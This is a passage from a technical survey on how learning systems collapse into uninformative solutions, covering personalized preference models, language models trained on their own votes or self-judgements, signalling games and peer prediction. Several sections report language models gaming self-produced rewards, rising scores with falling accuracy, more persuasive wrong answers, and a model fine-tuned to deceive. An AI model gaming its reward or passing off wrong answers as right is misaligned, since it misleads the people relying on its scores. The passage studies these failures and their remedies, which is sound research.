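In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL often undergoes posterior collapse. In the collapsed runs, replacing $z$ with random noise barely changed the predictions, because the model had become an ordinary single-reward model that ignored $z$.

Their remedy, *swap-guided preference learning* (SPL), came from comparing healthy and collapsed runs. For each user they invented an opposite user, by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair. In a healthy run on a simple dataset about pets, the encoder's mean for the opposite user was close to the negative of the original mean $\mu$, while the variance stayed the same. In a collapsed run, neither changed. SPL adds a loss that rewards this mirroring:

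$$L_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the variance and $\eta$ is a weight. An encoder that gives everyone the same non-zero mean has a first term of 1, and perfect mirroring brings it to 0. SPL also passes $z$ through a series of learned transformations that allow more complicated distributions than a Gaussian, and lets the reward model adjust how strongly $z$ affects each prediction. Training took less than 2% more computing time than VPL.

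The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. "Active" is the share of $z$'s dimensions whose mean varies noticeably between users.

| User types | KL weight | VPL accuracy (%) | VPL active (%) | SPL accuracy (%) | SPL active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0000003 | 62.5 | 0 | 63.6 | 92 |
| 2 | 0.000003 | 62.7 | 91 | 63.7 | 97 |
| 2 | 0.00003 | 62.5 | 91 | 63.4 | 90 |
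| 4 | 0.0000003 | 57.3 | 0 | 61.9 | 94 |
| 4 | 0.000003 | 57.1 | 0 | 62.2 | 96 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 57.2 | 0 | 62.5 | 86 |

A plain Bradley–Terry model scored 62.6% with two types and 57.4% with four. The two-type score is much higher than in Poddar and colleagues' test, so this version of the data presumably contains more comparisons on which the users agree.

With two user types, VPL was no more accurate with 91% of its dimensions active than with none. Those dimensions varied between users but didn't help predict what the users wanted. SPL gained about one point with two types and nearly five with four, so its variable does carry useful information. The mirroring loss alone wouldn't guarantee this. It depends only on the directions of the means, so means of 0.001 and −0.001 satisfy it almost as well as large ones. Any feature that reverses when the choices do would also satisfy it, such as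 whether the chosen response was the longer one.

The KL penalty for storing information in $z$ is too small to explain these collapses by itself. Kim and Kim's objective averages the log-likelihood over a user's comparisons, so with eight comparisons the true variational bound would give the KL term a weight of 1/8. The weights in the table are at least 4,000 times smaller, so encoding the user's group adds almost nothing to the loss. With two types, VPL collapsed at the smallest weight and recovered at the larger ones. Kim and Kim suggest that the reward model learns to ignore $z$ because noisy, hard-to-compress feedback makes $z$ unreliable early in training, and because the model can do fairly well from the text alone. Once the model ignores $z$, even a tiny KL term is enough to pull the encoder to the prior.

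### Rewards that become trivial early in training

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, observed a similar deadlock between a reward and a policy. They wanted to split a known reward $R(s)$ into several parts that an agent could pursue separately. A network gives each part a share of the reward in every state,

$$R_i(s) = R(s)\,\frac{e^{F_i(s)}}{\sum_j e^{F_j(s)}},$$

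and a separate policy learns to collect each part. The training objective is high when each policy collects a lot of its own part and little of the others. A part that is zero everywhere contributes nothing, so the objective discourages trivial rewards.

Training produced them anyway. In a small grid with a reward in each corner, the best split into four parts gives each part one corner. One run found it. Another put all four corners into a single part and left the other three parts empty, and a third run put three corners into one part and the remaining corner into another. The parts became trivial early in training and stayed that way. (Grimm and Singh chose these runs to illustrate the different outcomes, so they don't show how often each occurs.)

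The network learns from the rewards that a part's policy collects to enlarge that part, but the policy can learn to collect rewards only if the part is large enough to affect its training. If the part shrinks before the policy has found any rewards, neither the network nor the policy can improve. The formula for the shares also makes recovery harder, because the effect of $F_i$ on a part's share $s_i$ is proportional to $s_i(1-s_i)$, which is 0.25 for a share of one half but about 0.01 for a share of 1%.

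Grimm and Singh greatly reduced the problem by changing the weights in the objective. They weighted the term for part $i$ in proportion to $e^{-2U_i}$, where $U_i$ is the amount its policy collects, and scaled the weights to sum to 10. If one part of four collects nothing and the others collect 1 each, the empty part gets a weight of 7.1 and the others about 1 each, so training concentrates on the part most at risk. They also repeated each decomposition four times and kept the run with the best score. This works here because a trivial part lowers the score, whereas in BYOL or the two-button device a collapsed run would have looked best.

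## Language models trained on rewards they produce themselves

The reward models in the last section learned from human choices. Since 2025, many researchers have instead trained language models, mostly on mathematics problems, without anyone checking the answers. The model answers a question several times, a rule turns the model's own output into a score for each attempt, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then produces the next answers and scores, so the standard changes along with the answers. As with the two-button device, the score can rise because the answers have improved or because the standard has become easier to meet.

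### Votes, confidence and self-judgement

The most common score is a majority vote. *TTVS* (2026) sets out the version from test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the test questions themselves without their answers. If the model's $N$ attempts at a question end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the most frequent one becomes the label, and each attempt gets a reward for matching it:

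$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a].$$

Other scores measure the model's confidence. Let $\pi_t$ be its distribution over possible tokens (words or pieces of words) at position $t$, $y_t$ the token it chose, $T$ the length of the attempt, and $U$ a uniform distribution over tokens. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on each of five scores:

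| Score | Formula | What happened under long training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | $\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a]$ | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_t)$ | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | Very short answers |
| Average log probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Repetitive text |
| Negative entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Repetitive text |

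The probability score favours short answers because it multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, which are below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003. Averaging over the tokens removes this advantage but favours repetitive answers, because a phrase becomes very easy to predict once the model has repeated it a few times.

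A model can also judge its own answers. It reads a question and an attempted answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. An accepted answer gets a reward of 1.

Whichever score is used, training usually compares attempts at the same question. It makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all the attempts score the same, the question has no effect on the update.

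### How a vote reinforces itself

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various others 25% of the time. He and colleagues analyse an update that maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy. Its solution is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, each update multiplies the leading answer's weight by $e$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1:

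| Updates | Wrong answer (%) | Right answer (%) | Others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| 1 | 64 | 21 | 15 |
| 2 | 83 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 93 | 4 | 3 |

If the right answer had started at 40%, the same rule would have raised it to 93%. Training doesn't change which answer wins the vote in either case. It only makes a single attempt agree with the vote more often, which helps if the vote was right.

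Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability still approaches 1 as long as that answer keeps winning. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result. When He and colleagues trained on four problems separately, the leading answer's probability rose from 11–22% at step 5 to more than 98% at step 50.

In practice the winner also depends on chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by too few attempts from errors that remain however many attempts the model makes. In the example above, if the other answers are all different, the right answer would win about 44% of the time in a vote among eight attempts. With more attempts, the vote would more reliably pick the model's most likely answer, which is wrong in this example.

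Training on many questions can lead to a worse outcome, in which the model gives the same answer to all of them. The vote rewards consistent answers to each question but doesn't penalize repeating one answer across different questions. A model that always answers "0" therefore gets the full reward of 1, even on questions it has never seen, while a model that tries to solve a new problem and reaches its most common answer 60% of the time averages only 0.6.

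### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested majority voting on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts per question. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems that the model had not trained on. When the model trained on MATH or on old AIME exam problems, its peak accuracy was about the same as when it trained with the correct answers as labels. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed. The peak was roughly double the starting accuracy and 75% of what training with correct labels eventually reached. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

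The reward jumped as accuracy fell. By then the model was in constant collapse, producing an almost random string of tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a stranger example, in which a model trained on votes had to simplify a fraction and add its numerator and denominator. The model could still do the arithmetic, correctly working out $109 + 33 = 142$, but it no longer used the result and gave 0 as its final answer.

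He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent this by varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of attempts per question and a KL penalty. Nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the DAPO dataset. Drawing more attempts per question makes each vote more reliable, but it made collapse happen sooner. Runs collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer completed a full pass without collapsing.

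The starting model also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed by step 40 and a small Qwen base model by step 200, while a related model already trained on worked solutions stayed stable. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from later training with correct labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) likewise found that every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed under prolonged training. That model remained stable on MATH with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty, so the slow decline in He and colleagues' table doesn't hold for every model. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) also reports that several methods improved and then collapsed, but that its own method, GMAE, improved steadily.

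### Why training on wrong votes can still help

The worked example treats each question separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote on the MATH-500 test from 66.4% to 85.2%. The majority vote couldn't have improved if training on each question only reinforced that question's leading answer.

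They found that at ordinary batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question, and the rest comes from other questions in the batch. If the labelling errors on different questions push the weights in unrelated directions, their total grows only as the square root of the batch size, while the useful part that the questions share grows in proportion to the batch size. Reversing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of correct rewards at random therefore multiplies the length of the expected update by $1 - 2\varepsilon$ without changing its direction.

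Reward errors that push the model in the same direction don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20% of the rewards and measured the cosine between the resulting expected update and the correct one. It was about 1 when they chose which rewards to reverse at random, but 0.29 when they reversed those of the longest correct and shortest incorrect attempts. When they reversed 31% using the same length rule, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random ones, with a cosine close to 1 on all five models tested.

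He and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale. They trained separate copies of a model on six problems where the highest-scoring attempt was mostly wrong. Each copy became more confident in its mistakes, yet all of them learned to solve two other problems that the original model had got wrong.

This explains the early gains better than it explains the collapse. Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first 20 steps or so. Even in those steps, correct labels raised the accuracy of the majority vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while labels chosen by majority vote raised it to 77.2%. Errors from successive steps were also slightly aligned. If the model gets into the habit of giving the same final answer to every question, the questions share an error that a larger batch can't remove. Once that answer begins to win votes, averaging over questions no longer protects the model.

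### More convincing wrong answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on its own judgements. The model answered each GSM8K problem four times, judged its answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou made it answer with little or no working, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%.

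The pass rate can be this misleading only if the model is often wrong. If $c$ is its accuracy, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones, then

$$\text{pass rate} - c = (1-c)f - c(1-t) \leq 1 - c.$$

At 21% accuracy, the gap could therefore be up to 79 points, and it reached 74. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was 9 points.

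Freezing the judge does not solve the problem. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, so the answers themselves had become more persuasive. Training against a separate Llama judge still left a gap of 40 points. Zhou also tried rewarding only answers that three judges from different model families all accepted. The share of wrong answers that passed this test rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often.

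Changing the judge's procedure worked much better. Telling the judge to recompute the answer still let 72% of wrong answers through, but making it write down its own answer before comparing reduced this to about 1%. Zhou also used rewards from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. Over two rounds and three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the false scores, but accuracy stayed about the same.

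The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. Here the judge solved 93% of the problems, far more than the policy, presumably because only the judge could reason at length. In a programming test, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters did slightly worse when it had to commit to its own solution first. A judge that solves first also works much like a vote. If its weights were updated along with the policy's for long enough, both could in principle drift to giving the same single answer to every problem, and two rounds are too few to rule this out.

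### Rephrased questions and slow teachers

*Co-rewarding* directly tests whether safeguards from image encoders work for self-produced rewards. Its first version treats two phrasings of a question like two views of an image. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each training question. The majority answer to the original question is used to grade attempts at the rewritten one, and vice versa. An answer that depends on the wording should lose votes.

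Training with rephrased questions remained stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, the English part of DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because questions in MATH are easier to rephrase in varied ways. Rephrasing can delay collapse, or avoid it on some data, but collapse remains possible because a model that answers "0" to both versions of every question still gets the full reward. They compare the method to contrastive learning, but it has no negative examples, and in this respect it resembles training an image encoder on agreement alone.

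The second version takes its labels from a slowly updated teacher model, whose weights are a moving average of the trained model's weights, as in BYOL. The teacher answers each question eight times, and its majority answer is the label. Training stayed stable on both datasets, and the labels became steadily more accurate. Under ordinary majority voting, label accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

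These are the MATH-500 scores after training on DAPO-14k:

| Source of labels | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 71.2 | 39.2 |
| Model's own votes | 78.6 | 73.4 | 42.8 |
| Votes on rephrased questions | 78.4 | 73.8 | 46.0 |
| Frozen teacher | 78.0 | – | 45.0 |
| Moving-average teacher | 80.6 | 77.8 | 49.8 |
| Moving-average teacher and rephrasing | 81.6 | 79.2 | 48.6 |
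| Correct answers | 86.6 | 83.6 | 49.4 |

A slow teacher makes the constant solution harder to reach, since a change in the student's answers earns no reward until it has spread to the teacher. But it doesn't remove that solution either, because teacher and student would agree perfectly if both answered "0" every time. BYOL also needed a predictor to avoid collapse, and *Co-rewarding* has no equivalent. Its stability probably depends on starting with a pretrained model that already gives different answers to different questions.

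The teacher clearly outlasted ordinary voting under the same conditions, but it is still unclear whether it prevents collapse or only delays it. The published curves cover about 300 steps of 128 questions each, or about 38,000 questions. The most stable voting run by He and colleagues lasted for more than 60,000 questions before it collapsed, though with a smaller model and a lower learning rate.

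*M-GRPO* (2025) pools the slow copy's attempts with the current model's before taking the vote, so the current model still directly influences its own labels.

### Frozen labels, KL penalties and early stopping

Another option is to fix the standard completely. Shafayat and colleagues stored the original model's majority votes as labels and trained against them. Training was much more stable than with the moving vote, and accuracy was comparable. Internal Coherence Maximization also fixes its labels before training. Frozen labels remove the reward for constant answers, because a model that always answers "0" is right only on questions whose stored label is 0. They work better than a frozen judge because they exist before the model writes its new answers, so a persuasive wrong answer can't change them.

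The drawback of frozen labels is that they don't improve. In the table above, a frozen teacher did 2.6 to 4.8 points worse than a moving one. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, frozen labels delivered 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current votes, even though the two sets of labels were almost equally accurate. Frozen labels also preserve every wrong majority from the starting model. In the worked example, the student would still learn the answer that began at 40%.

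A model can collapse even with fixed rewards if it keeps training on the same attempts. In a deliberately extreme experiment, He and colleagues made 1,024 updates on a single batch of attempts, and accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero.

A KL penalty that holds the model near its starting point only delayed collapse under majority voting. He and colleagues used a weight of $\beta = 0.005$, which delayed collapse by about 40 steps, with more variation during training. In the worked example, a penalty measured from the starting model instead of the current one would keep the wrong answer's probability from rising above 64% if $\beta$ were 1. But training can multiply the leading answer's odds by up to $e^{1/\beta}$ under this penalty, and at $\beta = 0.005$ that is $e^{200}$, which is effectively no limit. A penalty strong enough to prevent collapse would also restrict useful learning.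 Results for the confidence scores were similar, except that self-certainty did not collapse with the penalty.

Training on easier questions can delay collapse longer. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of the DAPO questions where the original model's attempts agreed most, a subset they could select without labels. Accuracy did not collapse during three passes and reached about the same level as with training on the full set with correct answers.

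Very small training sets seem to avoid collapse. He and colleagues trained on subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. With so few problems, the model can learn a consistent answer to each one, rather than a single answer for all of them, and the updates stop once all its attempts agree. Accuracy on other problems improved even when the initial majority answer was wrong on nearly all of the 32 training problems. This may be why TTRL, which usually trains on small test sets, has been more stable than training on large collections.

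Early stopping ends training before the model reaches the collapsed solution, but doesn't remove that solution. The reward can't be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising as accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues instead checked accuracy on a labelled 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small labelled set was enough to choose a checkpoint close to the best one.

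## Uninformative codes and ratings between learners

A language model trained on its own votes can end up giving one answer to every question. Two separate learners can get stuck in a similar way when one sends signals and the other interprets them. If the signals don't mean anything yet, the interpreter gains nothing by using them, and the sender gains nothing by sending one signal rather than another.

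### Lewis signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard model of this situation in 1969. A sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes the possible outcomes. In a *signalling system*, each state has its own signal and the receiver always acts correctly. With three states and three signals, there are six signalling systems, one for each way of matching signals to states, and each has a payoff of 1. In a *pooling equilibrium*, the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal. If the sender always sends the same signal, the receiver learns nothing from it and does best by always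 choosing the act that suits the most probable state. The sender then gains nothing by varying the signal, because the receiver would act the same way regardless.

This is constant collapse divided between two learners, but it differs from the two-button device in one respect. There, the empty reading had the highest score. Here, pooling pays only 0.5 if there are two equally likely states, while a signalling system pays 1. The players stay in the worse outcome because leaving it takes a change by both of them. Suppose the sender uses signal 1 with probability $(1+s)/2$ in state 1 and $(1-s)/2$ in state 2, and the receiver chooses act 1 with probability $(1+t)/2$ after signal 1 and $(1-t)/2$ after signal 2. Their average payoff is

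$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + st).$$

The sender's gain from raising $s$ is proportional to $t$, and the receiver's gain from raising $t$ is proportional to $s$. When $s$ and $t$ are both zero, neither learner can gain by changing its own value alone. The payoff also reaches 1 when $s$ and $t$ are both $-1$, which is the same code with its signals swapped.

Swapping the meanings of two signals is harmless if both players do it, but not if only one does. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, note that signals still carry as much information about the world when the receiver responds to each one with the worst possible act. They therefore define a second kind of content, which depends on the states in which using a signal benefits both players. A sign flip by only one player destroys this content but leaves the information unchanged.

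### How learners get stuck

With two equally likely states, pooling is unstable. According to Skyrms, a standard model of evolution and imitation leads from almost every starting point to a signalling system. But if one state is much more common, a slightly informative signal may be useless to the receiver. Suppose state 2 occurs 80% of the time, and the sender uses signal 1 60% of the time in state 1 and 40% of the time in state 2. Signal 1 then raises the probability of state 1 from 20% to 27%, so the receiver should still choose act 2. The receiver should choose act 1 after signal 1 only if the sender is more than four times as likely to use that signal in state 1 as in state 2.

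An uninformative equilibrium is harder to leave when signaling and listening slightly reduce the players' payoffs. In one of Skyrms's examples, sending a signal lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3, and listening lowers the receiver's by 0.1. Both players would still do better if they shared a code, but a player who starts using one alone is strictly worse off.

Learners fail more often when there are more states, even if all the states are equally likely. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) gives failure rates for a simple learning rule in which each player repeats choices in proportion to their past success. About 9% of simulations with three states failed to reach a signalling system, 21% with four and 59% with eight. These failures are typically partial collapses. With three states, two may share a signal while the third has two signals to itself, which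 gives a success rate of two thirds. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that learners of this kind settle on such codes with positive probability, so more training wouldn't always fix them.

Pooling also leaves the receiver's response to unused signals undetermined, because that response is never trained. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) excludes this response when it checks whether learners have reached a pooling equilibrium.

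### Making one side move first

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get neural networks out of this deadlock by giving one of them an incentive to change before the other did. The speaker network saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 messages. The listener network saw the message and a second digit, and had to name the sum of the two digits. Without the added incentive, the networks didn't learn to communicate in any of 50 runs.

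One remedy adds a term to the speaker's loss that favours different messages for different digits, and it succeeded in 98% of runs. Another adds a term that favours a listener that acts differently after different messages, and it succeeded in 88%. In the formula above, each term pushes $s$ or $t$ away from zero, which gives the other learner something to gain. Eccles and colleagues observed this effect. The listener's potential gain from communication rose first with the speaker term, and the speaker's rose first with the listener term.

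Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener didn't work in any run. A speaker can influence a listener with messages unrelated to the digit, so this reward doesn't make the messages informative.

A term may succeed and still leave the code incomplete. In a second game, one agent could see treasure in one of four tunnels and the other could reach it. The two terms together raised the share of good runs from 28% to 94%, but in a typical run the first agent reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel.

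### A code for rules

*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, September 2026) applied the speaker term to a harder task. The speaker sees two to four worked examples of a rule that transforms coloured grids, such as "rotate, then swap two colours". It then sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32 to a second network, the executor, which sees only those symbols and a new grid and must produce the transformed grid. The speaker learns from how well the executor does.

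The rules combine one, two or three of 30 basic operations. The main test uses three-step rules, or *triples*, that never appear in training. Capone removed any test triple that was equivalent to a training rule after rotating, reflecting or recolouring the grids, which left 100 of the original 300. An answer counts as correct only if the whole grid is right.

The order of training made a large difference. Staged training, which starts with single operations, then adds pairs and then triples, reached 15.8% on new triples. Reversed staging, with pairs before single operations, reached 3.2%, and joint training, with everything mixed from the start, reached 2.3%. The jointly trained speaker sent nearly the same message whatever it saw. It had enough information to vary its messages, because Capone had already trained its image encoder with InfoNCE and frozen it, and that encoder could identify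 the single operation behind an unseen set of examples 93% of the time.

Capone's explanation is the pooling argument. Training compares four messages for each set of examples. Once the executor ignores the messages, all four work equally well, so the comparison gives the speaker nothing to learn from. Staging helps because the first stage contains only a few dozen equally common operations. An executor that always gets the same message does measurably worse there, so the speaker learns to vary its messages before the task becomes complicated.

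If this is right, making the speaker vary its messages directly should work without any staging. Capone added a bonus to joint training,

$$0.1\,\big[H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}\big],$$

where $p$ is the speaker's distribution over symbols for one set of examples and $\bar p$ is its average over the batch. This estimates the mutual information between the examples and the symbol at each of the eight positions, so neither a constant message nor a random one earns anything. Joint training then reached 15.0%, statistically indistinguishable from staged training.

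A third approach passes the executor's error back through the symbols, so the speaker learns how to change each message to help the executor. Accuracy was 18–19% in all three training orders. But this approach requires access to the executor's internals, which isn't available when a person is at one end of the channel.

The variety of the messages mattered less than the information they carried. One alternative reward doubled the number of distinct messages for the 30 operations, but half the operations still shared a single message and accuracy stayed at 1.9%. Across 50 runs, accuracy on new triples had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how often the message alone identified the triple. New executors also learned little from the collapsed speakers, so the original executors were not the only problem.

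Staging is less dependable than the bonus. In a small pilot with a pretrained language model, all the staged and joint runs collapsed, while the bonus produced an informative code in seven of eight cases. Capone also could not predict when collapse would occur. It never occurred with a different set of 17 operations, even under joint training.

The bonus also did little about partial collapse. When the speaker had to name 239 kinds of rule, it used only about 50 messages, and a decoder could identify the rule from them 9% of the time. The bonus raised this to at most 10%, except in one run with a larger weight, where it reached 14%. This may be partly because the bonus scores each position separately. A speaker that repeated one informative symbol eight times would get the full bonus but could send only 32 different messages.

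Languages that people learn from one another can also collapse. Capone reanalysed an experiment in which each participant learned invented words for 27 meanings from the previous participant's answers. After ten generations, two to five distinct words remained. When the experimenters removed duplicate words from what each new participant saw, about 16 remained.

### Paying raters for agreement

Paid raters can face the same temptation. Suppose a company wants ratings of restaurants but has no correct ratings to check them against. It can use *peer prediction*, which bases raters' pay on how their ratings relate to one another's. In the simplest version, raters are paid for agreeing, so they can do best by all saying "good" every time.

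Suppose half of the restaurants are good, and two honest raters each judge them with 80% accuracy and make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. Two raters who always say "good" agree 100% of the time, even if they have never visited the restaurants.

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a remedy in 2013, which Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, analysed and extended:

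1. Give each rater at least two items, with at least one item in common.
2. Secretly choose a shared item as the bonus item. Choose a different penalty item for each rater.
3. Pay both raters 1 if they agree on the bonus item. Subtract 1 if the first rater's report on one penalty item matches the second rater's report on the other.

The penalty measures how often the raters would agree if they were rating unrelated things:

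| What the raters do | Agreement on the same item (%) | Agreement on unrelated items (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "good" | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Report honestly | 68 | 50 | 18 |
| Both swap "good" and "bad" | 68 | 50 | 18 |
| Only one swaps | 32 | 50 | −18 |

In general, let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the probability that the first rater observes $i$ and the second observes $j$, minus what that probability would be if their observations were unrelated. If the raters report $F_i$ and $G_j$, the expected payment is

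$$\sum_{i,j} \Delta_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[F_i = G_j].$$

Every row and column of $\Delta$ sums to zero, so a rater who ignores the item earns zero on average, whatever the other rater does. For the two raters above, $\Delta$ is 0.09 for matching observations and −0.09 for mismatched ones.

This makes collapse unprofitable, but two learners can still get stuck in it. If $s$ and $t$ again measure how closely each rater's reports follow what they observed, the payment is $0.18\,st$, so a rater whose partner always says "good" gains nothing by reporting honestly, as in the signalling game.

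### What the payment assumes

The subtraction works only if the raters can't tell which items will count as bonuses and the items are alike before anyone looks at them. It also requires that raters care only about the payment, which might not be true of someone rating a friend's restaurant.

With more than two possible ratings, honest reporting earns the most only if observing one rating makes every *other* rating less likely from the second rater. Grades often violate this condition, because a 1 from one marker makes both a 1 and a 2 from another more likely. Two markers who partially collapse the scale, reporting 1 whenever they think the grade is 1 or 2, then collect the extra terms $\Delta_{12}$ and $\Delta_{21}$, both positive, and earn more than honest markers. Shnayder and colleagues looked at 325,523 peer assessments from online courses and found that most questions with three or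 more possible grades violated the condition.

The *correlated agreement* mechanism rewards any pair of reports that occur together more often than chance, including neighbouring grades. No strategy earns more than honest reporting, and ignoring the items earns strictly less. But some strategies that merge grades can earn as much as honest reporting, and the designer has to know which grades tend to occur together or estimate this from many reports.

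Swapped labels also score the same as truthful ones. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that this matters in practice, because raters would have to coordinate the swap and would gain nothing from it. That is reasonable for people, who already share a language, but two networks trained from random weights have no shared language. Their starting weights could determine whether the labels end up swapped, as they often did in interaction-grounded learning.

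Raters can also coordinate on the wrong concept. Suppose two people grading essays both say "good" whenever an essay is longer than the median. They agree every time on the same essay and half the time on unrelated ones, so each earns 50 points, compared with 18 for honest judgements at 80% accuracy. To address this problem, Shnayder and colleagues cite a proposal to check some reports against the truth, which would add an anchor.

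### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the idea to written answers, which rarely match word for word. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the *expert*, estimates how probable one model's answer $A_t$ is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer $A_s$. The second model's score is the improvement,

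$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

If all the models share the same prior beliefs about one another's answers, honesty is provably an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium as long as there are enough varied participants and experts. These theorems don't cover groups that collude.

The proof also requires the expert's probabilities to match how the participants behave. Suppose two models answer "yes" to everything. An expert with accurate probabilities would predict the second "yes" with certainty whether or not it had read the first, so the score would be 0. An expert that raised its probability from 50% to 90% after reading the first "yes" would award $\ln 1.8 = 0.59$ nats for an uninformative answer. Qiu and colleagues include a score that could train experts to give accurate probabilities,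 but their experiments used fixed experts.

In the main experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. But three of the four models supplying the answers were honest, so the majority position was also the truthful one.

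When two or more of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive answers higher scores. A smaller expert usually gave honest answers higher scores, with mixed results only when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues find that weak experts generally work better, perhaps because they depend more on the answers they are given. In one comparison, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The method also works much better in some subjects than in others. Average scores rose with accuracy across areas of mathematics (a correlation of 0.80), but fell as accuracy rose in general knowledge (−0.56).

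### Assuming that someone wants to be understood

Signalling games and peer prediction start without a trusted meaning for each signal, so they can't rule out an outcome where the meanings are swapped. In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed starting from a signal's literal meaning and assuming that the sender chose the signal to be understood. He called this assumption a *communication prior*.

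In his example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to work out which. She can say "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Taken literally, "red" fits both the triangle and the circle, and "not a pipe" fits all three objects, so Bob learns nothing from it. But Alice would have said "round" if she had the circle, so "red" must mean the triangle. By the same reasoning, "not a pipe" must mean the square.

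Bob can do this systematically. If $P_0(X \mid M)$ is his literal reading of message $M$, he repeatedly applies

$$P_{k+1}(X \mid M) \propto P_0(X \mid M)\,\mathbf{1}\big[M \text{ maximises } P_k(X \mid \cdot)\big],$$

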